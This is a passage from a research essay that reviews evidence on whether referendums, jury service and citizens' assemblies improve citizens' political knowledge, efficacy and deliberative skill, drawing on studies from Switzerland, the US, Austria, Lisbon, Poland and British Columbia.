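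In *Vote or deliberation*, Benz explains the result by comparing Denmark with Germany, which held no referendum. Danish politicians had to explain the treaty to win votes. Danes were also arguing about it with friends and colleagues, and anyone without a reasoned opinion was left out of those conversations. In the earlier formula for an informed vote, a referendum leaves each person's chance of deciding the outcome close to zero but makes learning easier and more rewarding.

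Benz and Stutzer also looked at surveys from 1992 to 1997 that asked about 120,000 people how well informed they felt. Feeling informed is close to internal efficacy, a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it. After seven of eight referendums, people felt better informed than the general trend would predict. However, the two largest gains were in Norway and Austria, where the surveys began only after the vote. Those results show that people felt better informed just after the referendum than later, but not that they felt better informed than before it.

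### Swiss cantons with more and fewer votes

Switzerland allows a comparison within one country because its 26 cantons differ in how many signatures citizens need to force a vote, how long they have to collect them and how much new spending can trigger a referendum. Stutzer scored these rights from one to six, with Geneva lowest at 1.75 and Basel-Landschaft highest at 5.69. After the 1995 national election, interviewers asked about 7,500 Swiss people how many parties sat in the federal government, who its president was and how many signatures a national initiative needed. Only 18% answered all three correctly.

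People in cantons with more direct democratic rights did better. Someone in Basel-Landschaft was 7.5 percentage points more likely to score one answer higher than a similar person in Geneva, about the same effect as a household income of 9,000 francs a month instead of 5,000. But French- and Italian-speaking cantons tend to have weaker direct democratic rights, and their residents may follow national politics less for other reasons. Adjusting for language cut the estimate roughly in half, and it disappeared in a smaller survey after the next election.

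Benz and Stutzer attribute the second result to an unusually popular president, Adolf Ogi, whom 84% of respondents could name. But an effect that one popular politician can hide is not very strong. Even in the first survey, people with more direct rights were no more likely to know how many signatures an initiative needs, which was the only question about direct democracy. They were up to 21 percentage points more likely to have discussed the election, which seemed to support the explanation from the Danish case, but this difference also disappeared after the adjustment for language.

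Stutzer later returned to the subject with Baltensperger and Meier, using better data. In *Overstrained citizens?* (2019), they used Swiss records covering more than 3,500 ballot propositions. The number of cantonal propositions on the same ballot as a national one varies, so they could compare what voters knew about national propositions on short and long ballots. Voters knew most about the content of a national proposition when there were no cantonal ones on the ballot, and less when there were many.

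This gives some support to the idea that delegation frees attention for other issues, and it counts against the view that every extra decision makes citizens more competent. It doesn't show that people with fewer votes know more overall, since a voter who half understands six proposals may have learned more than one who fully understands two.

Sweden provides a cleaner comparison, although researchers have used it to study other outcomes. After the country introduced universal suffrage, a population threshold partly determined whether a municipality used direct democracy or elected representatives. Places just above and just below the threshold should be alike in most other ways, so any differences probably come from the form of government. In *Direct Democracy and Women's Political Engagement*, Kim (2019) found that direct democracy made women's and men's political participation more equal.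 Kim argues that it signalled to women that politics was open to them and that they were competent to take part.

Equal participation doesn't guarantee equal influence. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (2014), which also uses the Swedish threshold, reports that direct democracies spent 40% to 60% less on public welfare than representative ones, and suggests this was because local elites could get their way more easily. Neither Swedish result concerns what residents knew or how well they argued.

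### The American dispute over ballot initiatives

About half of American states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot by collecting signatures, a procedure called the initiative. Most initiatives either fail at the ballot or are later struck down by courts. *Educated by Initiative* (Smith and Tolbert 2004) therefore suggests that what voters learn from the process may matter more than the laws it produces.

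Their early evidence was encouraging. Tolbert, McNeal and Smith (2003), in *Enhancing Civic Engagement*, used national election surveys from 1996, 1998 and 2000, and found that people exposed to initiatives were more likely to vote, gave more to interest groups and knew more about politics, though the effects differed between elections. Tolbert and Smith (2005), in *The Educative Effects of Ballot Initiatives on Voter Turnout*, estimated that each initiative on the ballot raised turnout by 0.7% in presidential elections and 1.7% in midterms, when less else draws people to the polls. (California's cities showed a similar pattern for local initiatives, though there the size of the effect hardly depended on what else was on the ballot.)

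The evidence that initiatives increase knowledge is weaker than the evidence that they increase turnout. In national surveys from 1978 to 2004, initiatives increased voting in six of seven midterm elections but in no presidential election. Voters in initiative states knew slightly more than voters elsewhere about who held which office and where the parties stood, but non-voters in those states knew no more than non-voters elsewhere. Initiatives had no clear effect on internal efficacy or on external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself.

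Seabrook, Dyck and Lascher (2015), in *Do Ballot Initiatives Increase General Political Knowledge?*, then ran a much larger test, with more than 120,000 voters in 48 states at the 2004, 2006 and 2008 elections. They measured exposure to initiatives by whether a state allowed them, how often people used them, how many were on the ballot and how much the campaigns spent. None of these clearly raised political knowledge, measured either by factual questions or by the interviewer's impression of the respondent. They also matched voters in initiative states with similar voters elsewhere, in case better-informed places had been more likely to adopt the procedure.

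The difference in design matters because everyone in a state lives under the same initiative rules. Two voters in Oregon also share newspapers, schools and senators, so they are not independent tests of those rules. The older national surveys were not designed to have a representative sample of each state. Seabrook and colleagues used surveys that were, and a statistical model that accounts for voters being grouped by state.

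By a rough calculation, if 1% of the variation in knowledge lies between states and interviews are spread evenly over 48 of them, a survey of 1,500 people is equivalent to about 1,150 independent interviews for this purpose. A survey of 120,000 is equivalent to about 4,600. The newer evidence is therefore about four times as strong, although its sample is 80 times as large. It makes a large effect on general knowledge unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

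Dyck and Lascher conclude in *Initiatives without Engagement* that initiatives do not increase people's general political knowledge, their trust in government or their confidence that they can influence it. Initiatives do sometimes bring people to the polls, and they draw in interest groups. Dyck and Lascher think this is because initiatives spread conflict, which can get people to vote without teaching them much.

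The European and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. They asked Europeans who had voted on the EU about the EU, but they asked Americans who had voted on issues such as car insurance about Congress and the parties. Seabrook and colleagues accept that initiatives may teach voters about the issue on the ballot. If so, voting on an issue teaches people about that issue, at least for a while, but not about politics in general.

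This suggests that delegation causes a narrower loss than Tocqueville and Mill feared. After a central bank takes over interest rates, voters might gradually stop understanding them but still follow taxes and schools as well as before. Britons know much more about taxation than about monetary policy, which fits that pattern. But a voter can learn what a proposal contains from a campaign leaflet without hearing a good argument from the other side.

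### Jurors who voted more

Jurors cannot avoid opposing arguments as easily as referendum voters can. They hear both sides, discuss the case with strangers and share responsibility for the verdict. They also don't volunteer, which reduces self-selection, although judges and lawyers excuse some of those summoned.

*Civic Awakening in the Jury Room* (Gastil, Deess and Weiser, 2002) tested Tocqueville's idea that jury service makes better citizens by matching court records with voting records in Thurston County, Washington. After accounting for how often each had voted before, jurors who had reached a verdict in a criminal trial voted more often afterwards than jurors who had not. *Jury Service and Electoral Participation* (Gastil, Deess and colleagues, 2008) extended the work to 13,237 jurors in eight counties across seven states. It found voting records for 65% of them, typically covering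 about five years before and five years after the trial. Using official records is a considerable advantage because people often tell interviewers that they voted when they did not.

The researchers used seated jurors whose trials ended early as the comparison group, because people who are never summoned or whom the court excuses differ from jurors. These trials ended because the judge declared a mistrial, the parties settled or something else stopped the case. Jurors have little control over such events, so the two groups should have been similar at the start.

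The table shows how many percentage points higher each group's voting rate was after service than that of jurors whose trials had collapsed, adjusted for earlier voting and county. Infrequent voters had voted in fewer than half of the elections before their trial. The researchers left out people who had voted in every election or none. An asterisk marks results that met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

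| | Criminal, infrequent voters | Criminal, frequent voters | Civil, infrequent voters | Civil, frequent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury reached a verdict | +4.3* | −0.7 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Jury deadlocked | +6.8* | +3.6 | −11.1 | −1.3 |
| Served only as an alternate | +2.2 | +3.0 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| Defendant pleaded guilty | +1.9 | −0.2 | – | – |

Only infrequent voters on criminal juries clearly voted more, casting one extra vote in every 15 to 25 elections. *The Jury and Democracy*, the team's later book with Cindy Simmons, gives the same range of 4% to 7%, according to the University of Washington's *Another Reason to Embrace Jury Duty* (2011). Very few civil juries deadlocked, so little can be concluded from the −11.1 figure.

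Two details suggest that more demanding discussions had a greater effect on later voting. Deadlocked juries deliberated for about nine hours on average, compared with less than four for other juries. Each additional criminal charge, which gives a jury more to decide, raised later voting by 1.3 points among infrequent voters. But a long case with many charges may be more memorable for reasons other than the discussion.

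The evidence that discussion raises turnout is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of jury service. Alternates hear the trial as spare jurors but leave before the jury deliberates, so they are the best available test of what discussion adds. Among infrequent voters on criminal juries, turnout was 2.2 points higher for alternates than for jurors from collapsed trials. Turnout for jurors who reached a verdict was only about two points higher than for alternates, a difference well within the margin of error. Sitting through the trial might therefore account for much of the gain.

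The researchers also used a lenient standard, counting a result as significant if chance would produce one as large, in the direction they had predicted, less than 10% of the time. The 4.3-point estimate would fail the more usual test, which uses 5% and allows for effects in either direction. A second study by the same team, in King County, Washington, found a 4.4-point increase among infrequent voters, also significant by the lenient standard. That agreement is reassuring, but the King County records ended in November 2004, less than nine months after the first of those jurors served.

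### Discussion, responsibility or just taking part

Tocqueville expected civil juries to teach the most, but they showed no overall effect on turnout. Hans, Gastil and Feller (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury*, looked again at 3,378 civil jurors to see whether the effect varied by type of case. Jurors' turnout rose by 3.8 points more when at least one defendant was an organisation, such as a company, than when all were individuals. It rose by 5.2 points more when the jury had to be unanimous than when a majority could decide.

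When a verdict must be unanimous, each juror has real responsibility because one person can block it. Under a five-sixths rule, ten of the twelve jurors can outvote the other two. That responsibility would explain why people might learn more from serving on a jury than from voting in a referendum, where one person almost never changes the result.

The details do not fit that explanation very well. The decision rule mattered most for jurors who did not deliberate. Their turnout rose by about 15 points under a unanimity rule and fell by 7 under majority rule, while turnout among jurors who did deliberate rose by 8 points under unanimity and 3 under majority rule. Hans and colleagues suggest that expecting a divided discussion may put people off. But all the unanimous juries were in Colorado and North Carolina, where turnout may have been rising for reasons unrelated to juries. The result for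 organisations is more reliable because it held after adjusting for differences between states.

The fall in voting among jurors who went home early also affects how to interpret the study of criminal juries. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that their design compares jurors who deliberated with jurors who did not, and cannot show how often either group would have voted without a summons. Some of the apparent benefit of deliberating could therefore come from lower turnout in the comparison group, among people disappointed at giving up several days for a trial that collapsed.

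People can also start voting more after a public duty that involves no deliberation. Spain drafts citizens by lottery to run polling stations for a day, checking voters' identities and counting the ballots. Artes and Jurado (2023), in *Compulsory civic duty and turnout*, followed 279 people who served in April 2019 and 1,319 who did not. Those who served were about 8% more likely to say they had voted in the next election, a month later. By November the difference had disappeared. Their answers to eleven questions about voting and democracy had not clearly changed at any point.

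The Spanish effect is similar in size to the American one, but it relies on self-reported voting. Artes and Jurado think that service prompted people who already believed in voting to act on that belief, mainly because nearly all of them voted on the day they served. Jurors get no such push because they don't serve at a polling station. The effect among American jurors seems to last longer, which might reflect a deeper experience or just several days of service instead of one. Still, a rise in turnout after jury service does not by itself show that jurors learned to deliberate.

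Direct evidence of learning is scarcer. Hans and colleagues cite a 1992 doctoral thesis by Paula Consolini, who found that some jurors gained political self-confidence and learned considerably more about the courts. As with referendums, people learned about the matter they were dealing with. Many jurors also think better of the courts after serving, but that is a gain in trust rather than deliberative capacity.

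Jury trials could help researchers learn what discussion adds to hearing the evidence. Some American courts choose the alternates by lot at the end of the trial, so everyone hears the same evidence but only some go on to deliberate. A few months later, researchers could test how well both groups handle an unfamiliar public dispute. If the jurors who deliberated did better than the alternates, the discussion would be the likely reason.

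## What citizens' assemblies do for their members

Members of a citizens' assembly deliberate for days, while most juries deliberate for a few hours. If practice makes people better at weighing public questions, the improvement should be clearer in assembly members than in jurors or referendum voters. But an assembly gives this practice to only a few people. Vilnius, a city of roughly 600,000 people, held its first assembly in 2025 with 39 members. The assembly considered the matter on behalf of nearly all the other residents, as a panel of experts would have.

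### How an assembly runs

Organisers first choose a question. DemNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide from an organisation that promotes assemblies, recommends giving members a clear task. A lottery then picks the members in two stages. DemNext's *Notes from Vilnius’ first citizens’ assembly* reports that the city invited 13,000 residents at random and received 731 positive replies, about 6%, compared with the usual 2% to 3% in Europe. The organisers then drew 54 of these volunteers, who together resembled the city in gender, age, nationality, neighbourhood, social background and usual means of transport. Of these, 39 took part, meeting seven times for 45 hours in total.

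The second draw has to correct for who volunteers. In 2024 Marlene Engelhorn, an Austrian heiress who campaigns for wealth taxes, set up the Good Council, which asked 50 residents to discuss the distribution of wealth and give away €25 million of her money. An algorithm worked out which groups of 50 volunteers would match the population on nine characteristics, kept each volunteer's chance of selection as equal as it could, and picked one group at random (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025, *The Good Council*).

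Those chances were still far from equal. Nine members had a higher education and nine had only compulsory schooling. Among the unselected volunteers who agreed to be studied, the shares were 47% and 5%. If all 1,422 volunteers in the draw had the same mix, someone with a higher education had about a 1 in 74 chance of a seat, compared with about 1 in 8 for someone with only compulsory schooling.

Members then learn about the subject. On its first two weekends, the Good Council heard from experts on wealth, inheritance and taxation, and discussed philosophical ideas about fair distribution. After that, members split into six groups on subjects such as housing and health, and reported back regularly to the full council. Professional facilitators ran the meetings. A facilitator's job in any assembly is to keep the discussion moving and give quieter people a chance to speak.

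Finally, members draft recommendations and decide on them. Most assemblies vote, but the Good Council agreed to stop whenever somebody raised a serious objection, unless the objector was content to have it recorded. Although most assemblies can only recommend, some Polish cities promise to carry out any recommendation that wins 80% support, according to Adam Mickiewicz University's *First National Citizens' Panel in Poland*. Because a trust already held the money, the Good Council's decision about it was binding.

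### Who says yes

Quotas can correct for age and education but not for everything that makes a person volunteer. In *Representative Personalities?*, Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues (2024) report a large experiment with invitation letters in Austria. Under the standard invitation, participants differed from the population in locus of control, the extent to which people think their own actions, rather than outside forces, determine what happens to them. Locus of control is close to political efficacy, so confidence among assembly members may just reflect the kind of people who volunteer.

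The best recent studies address self-selection by comparing members with volunteers who were not selected in the draw, so that chance largely decides who falls in which group. Because these studies include only volunteers, they can't show what an assembly would do for people who ignored the invitation.

Disslbacher and colleagues added a third group, a survey of 1,002 Austrian residents. This lets them divide the difference between members and the public into two parts:

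members − public = (members − unselected volunteers) + (unselected volunteers − public)

The first part is the effect of participating, and the second is self-selection. The table shows both in points on a scale from 0 to 100, after adjusting for education, age, income and other characteristics. For knowledge, the points are the percentage of people who answered correctly. An asterisk marks differences that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The parts do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted each comparison separately.

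| | Effect of taking part | Self-selection | Members compared with the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how much the richest 1% own | +30.6* | +5.0 | +35.0* |
| Support for wealth and inheritance taxes | 0.0 | +10.6* | +13.8* |
| Agreement with own group's favourite tax design | +40.7* | +10.6* | +53.8* |
| Political efficacy | −5.2* | +1.7 | −3.2 |
| Political activity | −10.5* | +10.7* | +2.6 |

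The second row shows that members were much keener than the public on taxing wealth, but the volunteers already supported these taxes. Without the volunteers as a middle group, researchers could have wrongly concluded that the council had persuaded its members. Haselmayer (2025), in *Participation in the Good Council*, also found that people's reasons for volunteering varied with their background and attitudes.

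The surveys can also reintroduce self-selection. Only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers agreed to join the study, and fewer than 40 members answered the questions used in the table. Because the draw favoured people with less education, the comparison depends more on statistical adjustment than it would with a simple random draw.

### What members learned in Austria

The gain in knowledge is large. Just over 40% of members could say roughly how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1% own, compared with 15% of unselected volunteers. But this was a single question about the council's main subject, so it doesn't measure whether members understood, for example, how a wealth tax might affect investment.

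Members also came to agree on how to tax wealth. About 87% favoured a wealth tax that exempts the first €1 million, and 77% favoured the same exemption for inheritances. They may have chosen this threshold after weighing the options, but the council's website had presented it, and members often returned to it in their discussions. Disslbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of information, discussion and persuasion. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of good deliberation, since people can also agree by adopting what the organisers present.

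The paper's summary reports no measurable effect on efficacy, but the main comparison shows a fall of about five points, which is statistically significant by the usual standard. A second method, which compares changes since just before the council met, gives a fall of six points that is significant only by a more lenient standard. After eight months there was no clear difference between the groups. The lower political activity in the table is easier to explain, because members had been less active than the other volunteers before the council began, and the gap did not clearly change.

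Even a real fall in efficacy need not mean that members became less capable. Survey respondents were asked whether they could understand and assess important political issues. Someone who has spent six weekends learning how complicated taxation is might rate their own understanding lower than before, even though they could now judge a tax proposal better.

### What members learned in Lisbon

Lisbon's assembly belongs to the city government. The mayor chooses the topic (climate change in 2022, the "15-minute city" in 2023) and an outside organisation draws the 50 members by lot, according to *2024 Award "Best Practice in Citizen Participation"*, a profile from OIDP, an international network on participatory democracy. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that members had more formal education than other residents and were more likely to have white-collar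 jobs, because the draw did not reserve seats for particular groups.

*The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*, which *Political Science Research and Methods* has conditionally accepted, uses the random draw to measure how two full days of discussion affected members. They learned more about the issue and thought it more important, and their external efficacy rose. Their internal efficacy did not rise, and they became no better at recognising how hard it is to decide collectively. The results held for two editions of the assembly.

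Successive versions of this research report different effects on trust. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, apparently the earliest, found no evidence that members came to trust institutions more. A later preprint of *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* listed trust among the main gains, and the accepted version calls it an exploratory finding. This result is best treated as unsettled. Every version reports gains in knowledge, salience and external efficacy, as well as members' failure to appreciate the difficulty of collective decisions.

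That failure matters more for deliberative capacity than the lack of a gain in confidence. A member may go home knowing more about climate change and believing that the council listens, but still not see why a council with limited money and divided residents disappoints so many of them. Like referendum voters and jurors, members seem to have learned about the matter in front of them. Two days may be too short to learn more than that.

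### Does a link to government help?

Disslbacher and colleagues suggest that members of the Good Council gained no efficacy because a private person had organised it and no politician had to respond to their views on tax. A German experiment fits this explanation. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* studied six electoral districts, where 435 randomly selected residents took part in assemblies with their members of parliament, and compared these participants with 2,748 other residents. Participants gained substantially in trust, efficacy and political participation.

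This explanation works better for external efficacy than for internal efficacy. People have good reason to think that politicians listen if they have just spent time with one who did. It is less obvious why a politician's presence should make them feel more competent, and in Lisbon the link to government did not have that effect. (Town hall meetings in another German city produced the same pattern as Lisbon's assembly.)

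Unlike most assemblies, the Good Council also gave its members full control over a large sum of money. In the earlier formula for an informed vote, *s*, the share of the outcome that participants control, was 1 for the €25 million and close to zero for Austrian tax law. If real responsibility were enough to make people confident about politics, these members should have become more confident. Perhaps they saw giving the money away as charity and drew no conclusions about politics from it.

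### Poland's assembly on energy poverty

Poland held its first national assembly in October and November 2022, on how to help people who cannot afford to heat their homes or run appliances. The Stocznia Foundation, a civil society organisation, brought together nearly 100 people for two weekends in Warsaw, and they voted online on the fifth day. They made more than 100 recommendations, none of them binding. Paulis and Pospieszna (2024), in *Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy?*, surveyed 68 members on the first day and again on the last.

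The Polish results look better than those from Austria and Lisbon. Members' sense of being informed about energy poverty rose from 5.9 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Internal efficacy rose from 3.0 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and belief in other people's political competence rose from 2.7 to 3.1. Interest in politics hardly changed, but it was already high, with about 68% of surveyed members fairly or very interested, compared with 42% of Poles in general.

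Paulis and Pospieszna also tested whether an assembly does more for people who are unhappy with democracy or hold radical views. They counted 25 members as dissatisfied and 16 as radical, meaning close to either end of the left-right scale. Both groups felt better informed and more competent afterwards, but neither changed significantly more than the members they were compared with. Dissatisfied members also came to think better of other people's competence, while radical members' opinion of it showed no clear change.

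Paulis and Pospieszna take this as a sign that the benefits are universal, but the groups are too small to support that conclusion. With 16 radicals and 38 moderates, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is large for a change in attitudes. The assembly could have done noticeably more, or less, for radical members without the survey detecting it. The other 14 of the 68 members would not place themselves on the left-right scale. The dissatisfied and radical members were also more interested in politics than the rest at the start, so they may not resemble the disaffected citizens whom organisers most want to reach.

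The design supports a causal claim only weakly because there was no comparison group. Europe was in an energy crisis that autumn, and anyone who followed the news might have felt better informed about heating costs by mid-November. About a third of the members did not complete the surveys, and they may have been the less enthusiastic ones. The assembly is still the most likely reason for much of the change in how informed members felt, since they had just spent two weekends on the subject. Its effect on internal efficacy is less certain, as the surveys measured this with only one statement, that politics is too complicated "for people like me". The surveys also asked members how informed they felt without testing what they knew, partly because Paulis and Pospieszna feared that a quiz would make members feel judged.

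### Why a review of many studies is more favourable

People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens’ Assemblies* draws on 66 studies from 24 countries and concludes that assemblies "reliably increase the knowledge, skills, and political efficacy" of their members. It also says they can help people with more extreme views find common ground. The evidence from Austria and Lisbon agrees with the conclusion about knowledge. The evidence from Poland and the German districts agrees with the conclusion about efficacy, but Austria's does not, and Lisbon's does only in part.

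Part of the gap comes from how the review counts evidence. Each of its 19 findings needed support from at least three studies. That is a low threshold when 66 are available, because a finding can meet it even if several other studies contradict it. Counting studies also gives a survey without a comparison group the same weight as an experiment. If such surveys tend to overstate the benefits, adding more of them makes an overstated conclusion look better supported.

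People Powered also says openly that it wrote the review partly to help people advocate for assemblies. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a summary for campaigners will naturally give more space to what assemblies achieve than to findings of no effect. "Efficacy" can also mean either internal or external efficacy, so an assembly that raises only external efficacy, as Lisbon's did, can count as a success even though its members feel no more capable than before.

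Weak study designs can't explain the whole gap, since the German experiment had a large comparison group and still found gains. It seems that assemblies usually teach members about the topic, but only some make them feel more effective.

### An assembly from the inside

Surveys at the end of an assembly may make it look better than it was for another reason. In 2019 a political scientist who had written about deliberative democracy for ten years was picked by lottery for an assembly on air quality in Kingston upon Thames, in London. It had just over 40 members and met over two weekends. The scholar thought it was well run, but left doubting several things that researchers in the field tend to assume.

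On the last afternoon, some members complained that the recommendations had been rushed and that the council would ignore them, though the council did take them seriously. One man who had arrived full of enthusiasm said he now felt cynical, but he then wrote a kind evaluation because he did not want to cause trouble or put anyone out of a job. If many members are this polite, a survey taken on the last day will overstate their satisfaction and confidence.

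Members learned less evenly than the programme implied. They got tired during two days of presentations and remembered odd fragments. The speaker who most impressed members at the scholar's table worked for an energy company and kept telling everyone to question the facts, but offered no evidence of his own. Yet members grew more willing to assert what they thought they knew, whether or not it was right. People can evidently gain confidence without gaining knowledge, which is a problem for studies that ask them how well informed they feel.

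Members also avoided disagreeing. One well-liked older man said he was relieved to have heard from an expert that his wood burner did not pollute the air, when the expert had said the opposite. Everyone at the table noticed, but nobody corrected him, because it would have embarrassed him. The episode is small, but a group that won't correct a plain factual error gets little practice in weighing claims.

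Participation was also unequal. Younger members and people from ethnic minorities often sat apart during breaks. One of them, a recent immigrant worried about his son's breathing, said almost nothing in the group discussions, and when he did speak, he asked an expert for medical advice. He seems to have got little practice in deliberating, even though he had been drawn as a member.

This is one person's account of one assembly, and a specialist in deliberation may notice failures that matter little to others. We can't infer from it how common such moments are, but a questionnaire would have missed nearly all of them.

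### Reasoning skill and lasting gains

These studies recorded what members knew, or how informed and capable they felt, but none measured whether members reasoned better afterwards. Other researchers have scored the discussions inside assemblies, which tend to do well on mutual respect. Like the recordings of NICE's Citizens Council, these scores cover only the meetings themselves.

The same problem applies to what assemblies produce. In France, 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate met over seven weekends in 2019 and 2020 and wrote 149 proposals. Lawyers turned many of these into legal language, and 68 members reviewed the lawyers' versions and rejected five out of 95. Checking whether a legal text still says what you meant is demanding, and the members' work is good evidence that ordinary people can handle complex policy. But they had help from lawyers and technical experts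 throughout. Nobody seems to have run the removal test, which would measure how members approach a new issue without that help.

Evidence on how long the gains last is also thin. Eight months after the Good Council, members were still more likely than unselected volunteers to know how much the richest 1% own, but their advantage had fallen from 31 points to 16. Only 21 members answered that question, and the remaining difference is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Their agreement about tax design lasted better, with a gap of 31 points.

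Longer studies come from events related to citizens' assemblies. *America in One Room* brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a weekend in 2019 to discuss national issues, without asking them to draft recommendations. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants voted differently from a control group about a year later, which they attribute to greater engagement with politics. *Deliberative Democracy and Citizenship*, an earlier study that followed participants in a large American town meeting over time, found only partial support for a gain in efficacy. Both studies concern motivation and confidence, and neither shows that participants were still better at weighing an argument.

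## Citizens' assemblies and the people who do not sit in them

A citizens' assembly, like a central bank, may take away a reason for people who did not sit in it to think about the issue, or it may help them think about it.

Studies of the wider public measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: acceptance of an assembly's recommendation, trust in the assembly, and understanding of the issue. Suppose an assembly recommends charging drivers to enter a city. One resident may accept the recommendation because she wants quieter streets. Another may trust the assembly because he has heard that its members were chosen by lottery. A third may understand the charge, including who would pay it and how it would affect traffic. Only understanding is part of deliberative capacity, and trust can reduce understanding, since someone who trusts the assembly completely has no need to study the charge.

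### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont makes the fullest case against giving assemblies the power to decide in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An earlier essay, Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, sets out much of the argument more briefly. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they must obey as their own.
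2. An assembly is useful because its members learn and argue, and often change their minds.
3. The wider public has not done this, so by the end the members no longer think like the people they were meant to resemble.
4. Members also disagree with one another, and an outsider cannot tell whether the majority or the minority shares his or her values.
5. An outsider who follows the majority therefore has no reason to expect the decision that he or she would have made with the same information.
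6. This is blind deference, and a public that defers blindly no longer governs itself, even if the decisions are good.

Supporters often say that an assembly is both a mirror, because the lottery makes it resemble the population, and a filter, because discussion improves its members' opinions. Lafont replies that the filtering makes the assembly less representative. Members whose opinions have changed cannot claim to speak for people who still think otherwise, and if no opinions changed, an ordinary poll would do. She cites the political scientist John Parkinson, who pointed out that members become more like experts on the issue than like ordinary citizens. On this view, an assembly with power is close to an expert body recruited by lottery.

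Supporters could stop claiming that assemblies mirror the public and instead defend them on the grounds that they make good decisions. Lafont thinks this argument justifies too much. If only the quality of decisions matters, organisers might do better to bring in foreign specialists, or to exclude residents who are likely to be biased, as courts do with jurors. It would also be hard to explain why uninformed citizens should vote in elections.

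In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics, Lafont (2020) clarifies that the "blind" deference she objects to is following a body without any reason to think that it shares one's aims. Voters can defer blindly in this sense even if they chose the body carefully and believe that it usually gets things right. Lafont does not object when voters who know nothing about pension law follow a party that shares their aims.

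Lafont also predicts that bypassing the public will not work for long. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed taking criminal sentencing away from politicians, who can exploit a horrific crime to win votes, and giving it to a commission of experts and representatives of the public. Lafont answers that informing the commission leaves everyone else as easy to inflame as before. She argues that no politician could bring back the death penalty in Europe after one terrible murder, because European opinion on it is settled.

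This applies the erosion claim to assemblies, but the example is weaker than it looks. France abolished the death penalty in 1981, when polls still showed majority support for keeping it, and public opinion turned against it later. An issue can evidently become settled after a decision most of the public opposed.

### Reasons to follow an assembly anyway

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren argued in 2012 that citizens who have no time for an issue can reasonably trust an assembly's recommendation. Warren and John Gastil developed the idea in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* (2015). A good adviser has to be competent and want what you want. Politicians and campaigners know a lot but use their knowledge to defend their side, while people without a side usually know little. Assembly members have studied the issue, and most have no career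 or cause that depends on the answer. Warren and Gastil call such a body a "trusted information proxy". They regard trusting it as an exercise of judgment, which also leaves people more time for issues where they trust nobody.

Lafont replies that outsiders have no more reason to identify with an assembly's majority than with its minority. This seems too strong. If a large and truly random assembly splits 65 to 35, someone with no idea which side they would have taken has about a 65% chance that it would have been the majority. With a split of 90 to 10, the chance is about 90%. Lafont accepts a similar point from the philosopher Robert Goodin, that people are not deferring blindly if they follow majorities because this gets them their own way most often.

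The calculation works only for people who know nothing relevant about themselves. A devout Catholic has a good idea of which side he would take on abortion, so he learns little from the overall split. Real assemblies also consist of volunteers. Lafont's objection is therefore strong for moral conflicts and weak for a technical question on which members nearly all agree. Even where deferring is reasonable, the person who defers has learned nothing about the issue.

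In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for putting assemblies of randomly selected citizens at the centre of lawmaking. In her view, elections favour people who already stand out, whereas a lottery gives everyone an equal chance to govern, and a varied group often solves problems better than a group of similar people.

Giving assemblies power would give their members more reason to study the issues, but it would do little to give everyone else practice in deliberating. If a country of 50 million adults filled 100 assemblies of 150 people every year for 50 years, at most 750,000 people would serve, or about 1.5% of adults. The rest would need some other reason to follow the issues. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about selection by lot, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the public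 could examine bills as they passed between the two. This would give people an occasion to think about a bill, as parliamentary debates do now, but many would ignore it.

Lafont supports assemblies that help the wider public make up its own mind. She compares them to newspapers, which can improve public debate even though only a few people write them. Before a referendum, for instance, an assembly could give voters the main facts and the best arguments on each side. But she and Warren disagree about whether a voter may skip the arguments and copy the assembly's answer.

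### British Columbia's voters

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly to review its voting system. Organisers drew one man and one woman from each electoral district, and the members spent ten months studying the options, holding public hearings and deliberating. More than 90% of them backed the single transferable vote, under which voters rank candidates and each district elects several. In a referendum in May 2005, 57.7% of voters agreed, just short of the 60% the law required.

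Most voters knew little about the proposed system. According to surveys that Warren and Gastil cite, many instead considered who was proposing it. About three fifths mainly wanted to know whether the assembly's members were people like themselves. A more educated group also wanted to know whether the members were competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes.

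This is good evidence that an assembly can win trust, though people who already wanted reform may have paid more attention to the assembly. Many people also seem to have voted for a system they could not have explained, which is what Lafont worries about. But nine in ten assembly members agreed, which gave undecided voters a fairly good reason to follow the assembly.

The province voted on the system again in 2009, and only 39% said yes. Warren and Gastil think that voters had forgotten the assembly by then and so could no longer rely on it. If they are right, the second vote happened to test how people would decide without the assembly, and the result suggests that many voters in 2005 had relied on its judgment without forming their own. But the second referendum, unlike the first, had publicly funded campaigns on both sides, so some people may have voted no because they had learned more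 about the system.

### One page for every voter

The US state of Oregon has tried to pass on what members learn as well as what they decide. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, which the legislature created in 2009, a small panel studies one ballot proposal and writes a one-page statement about it for all voters.

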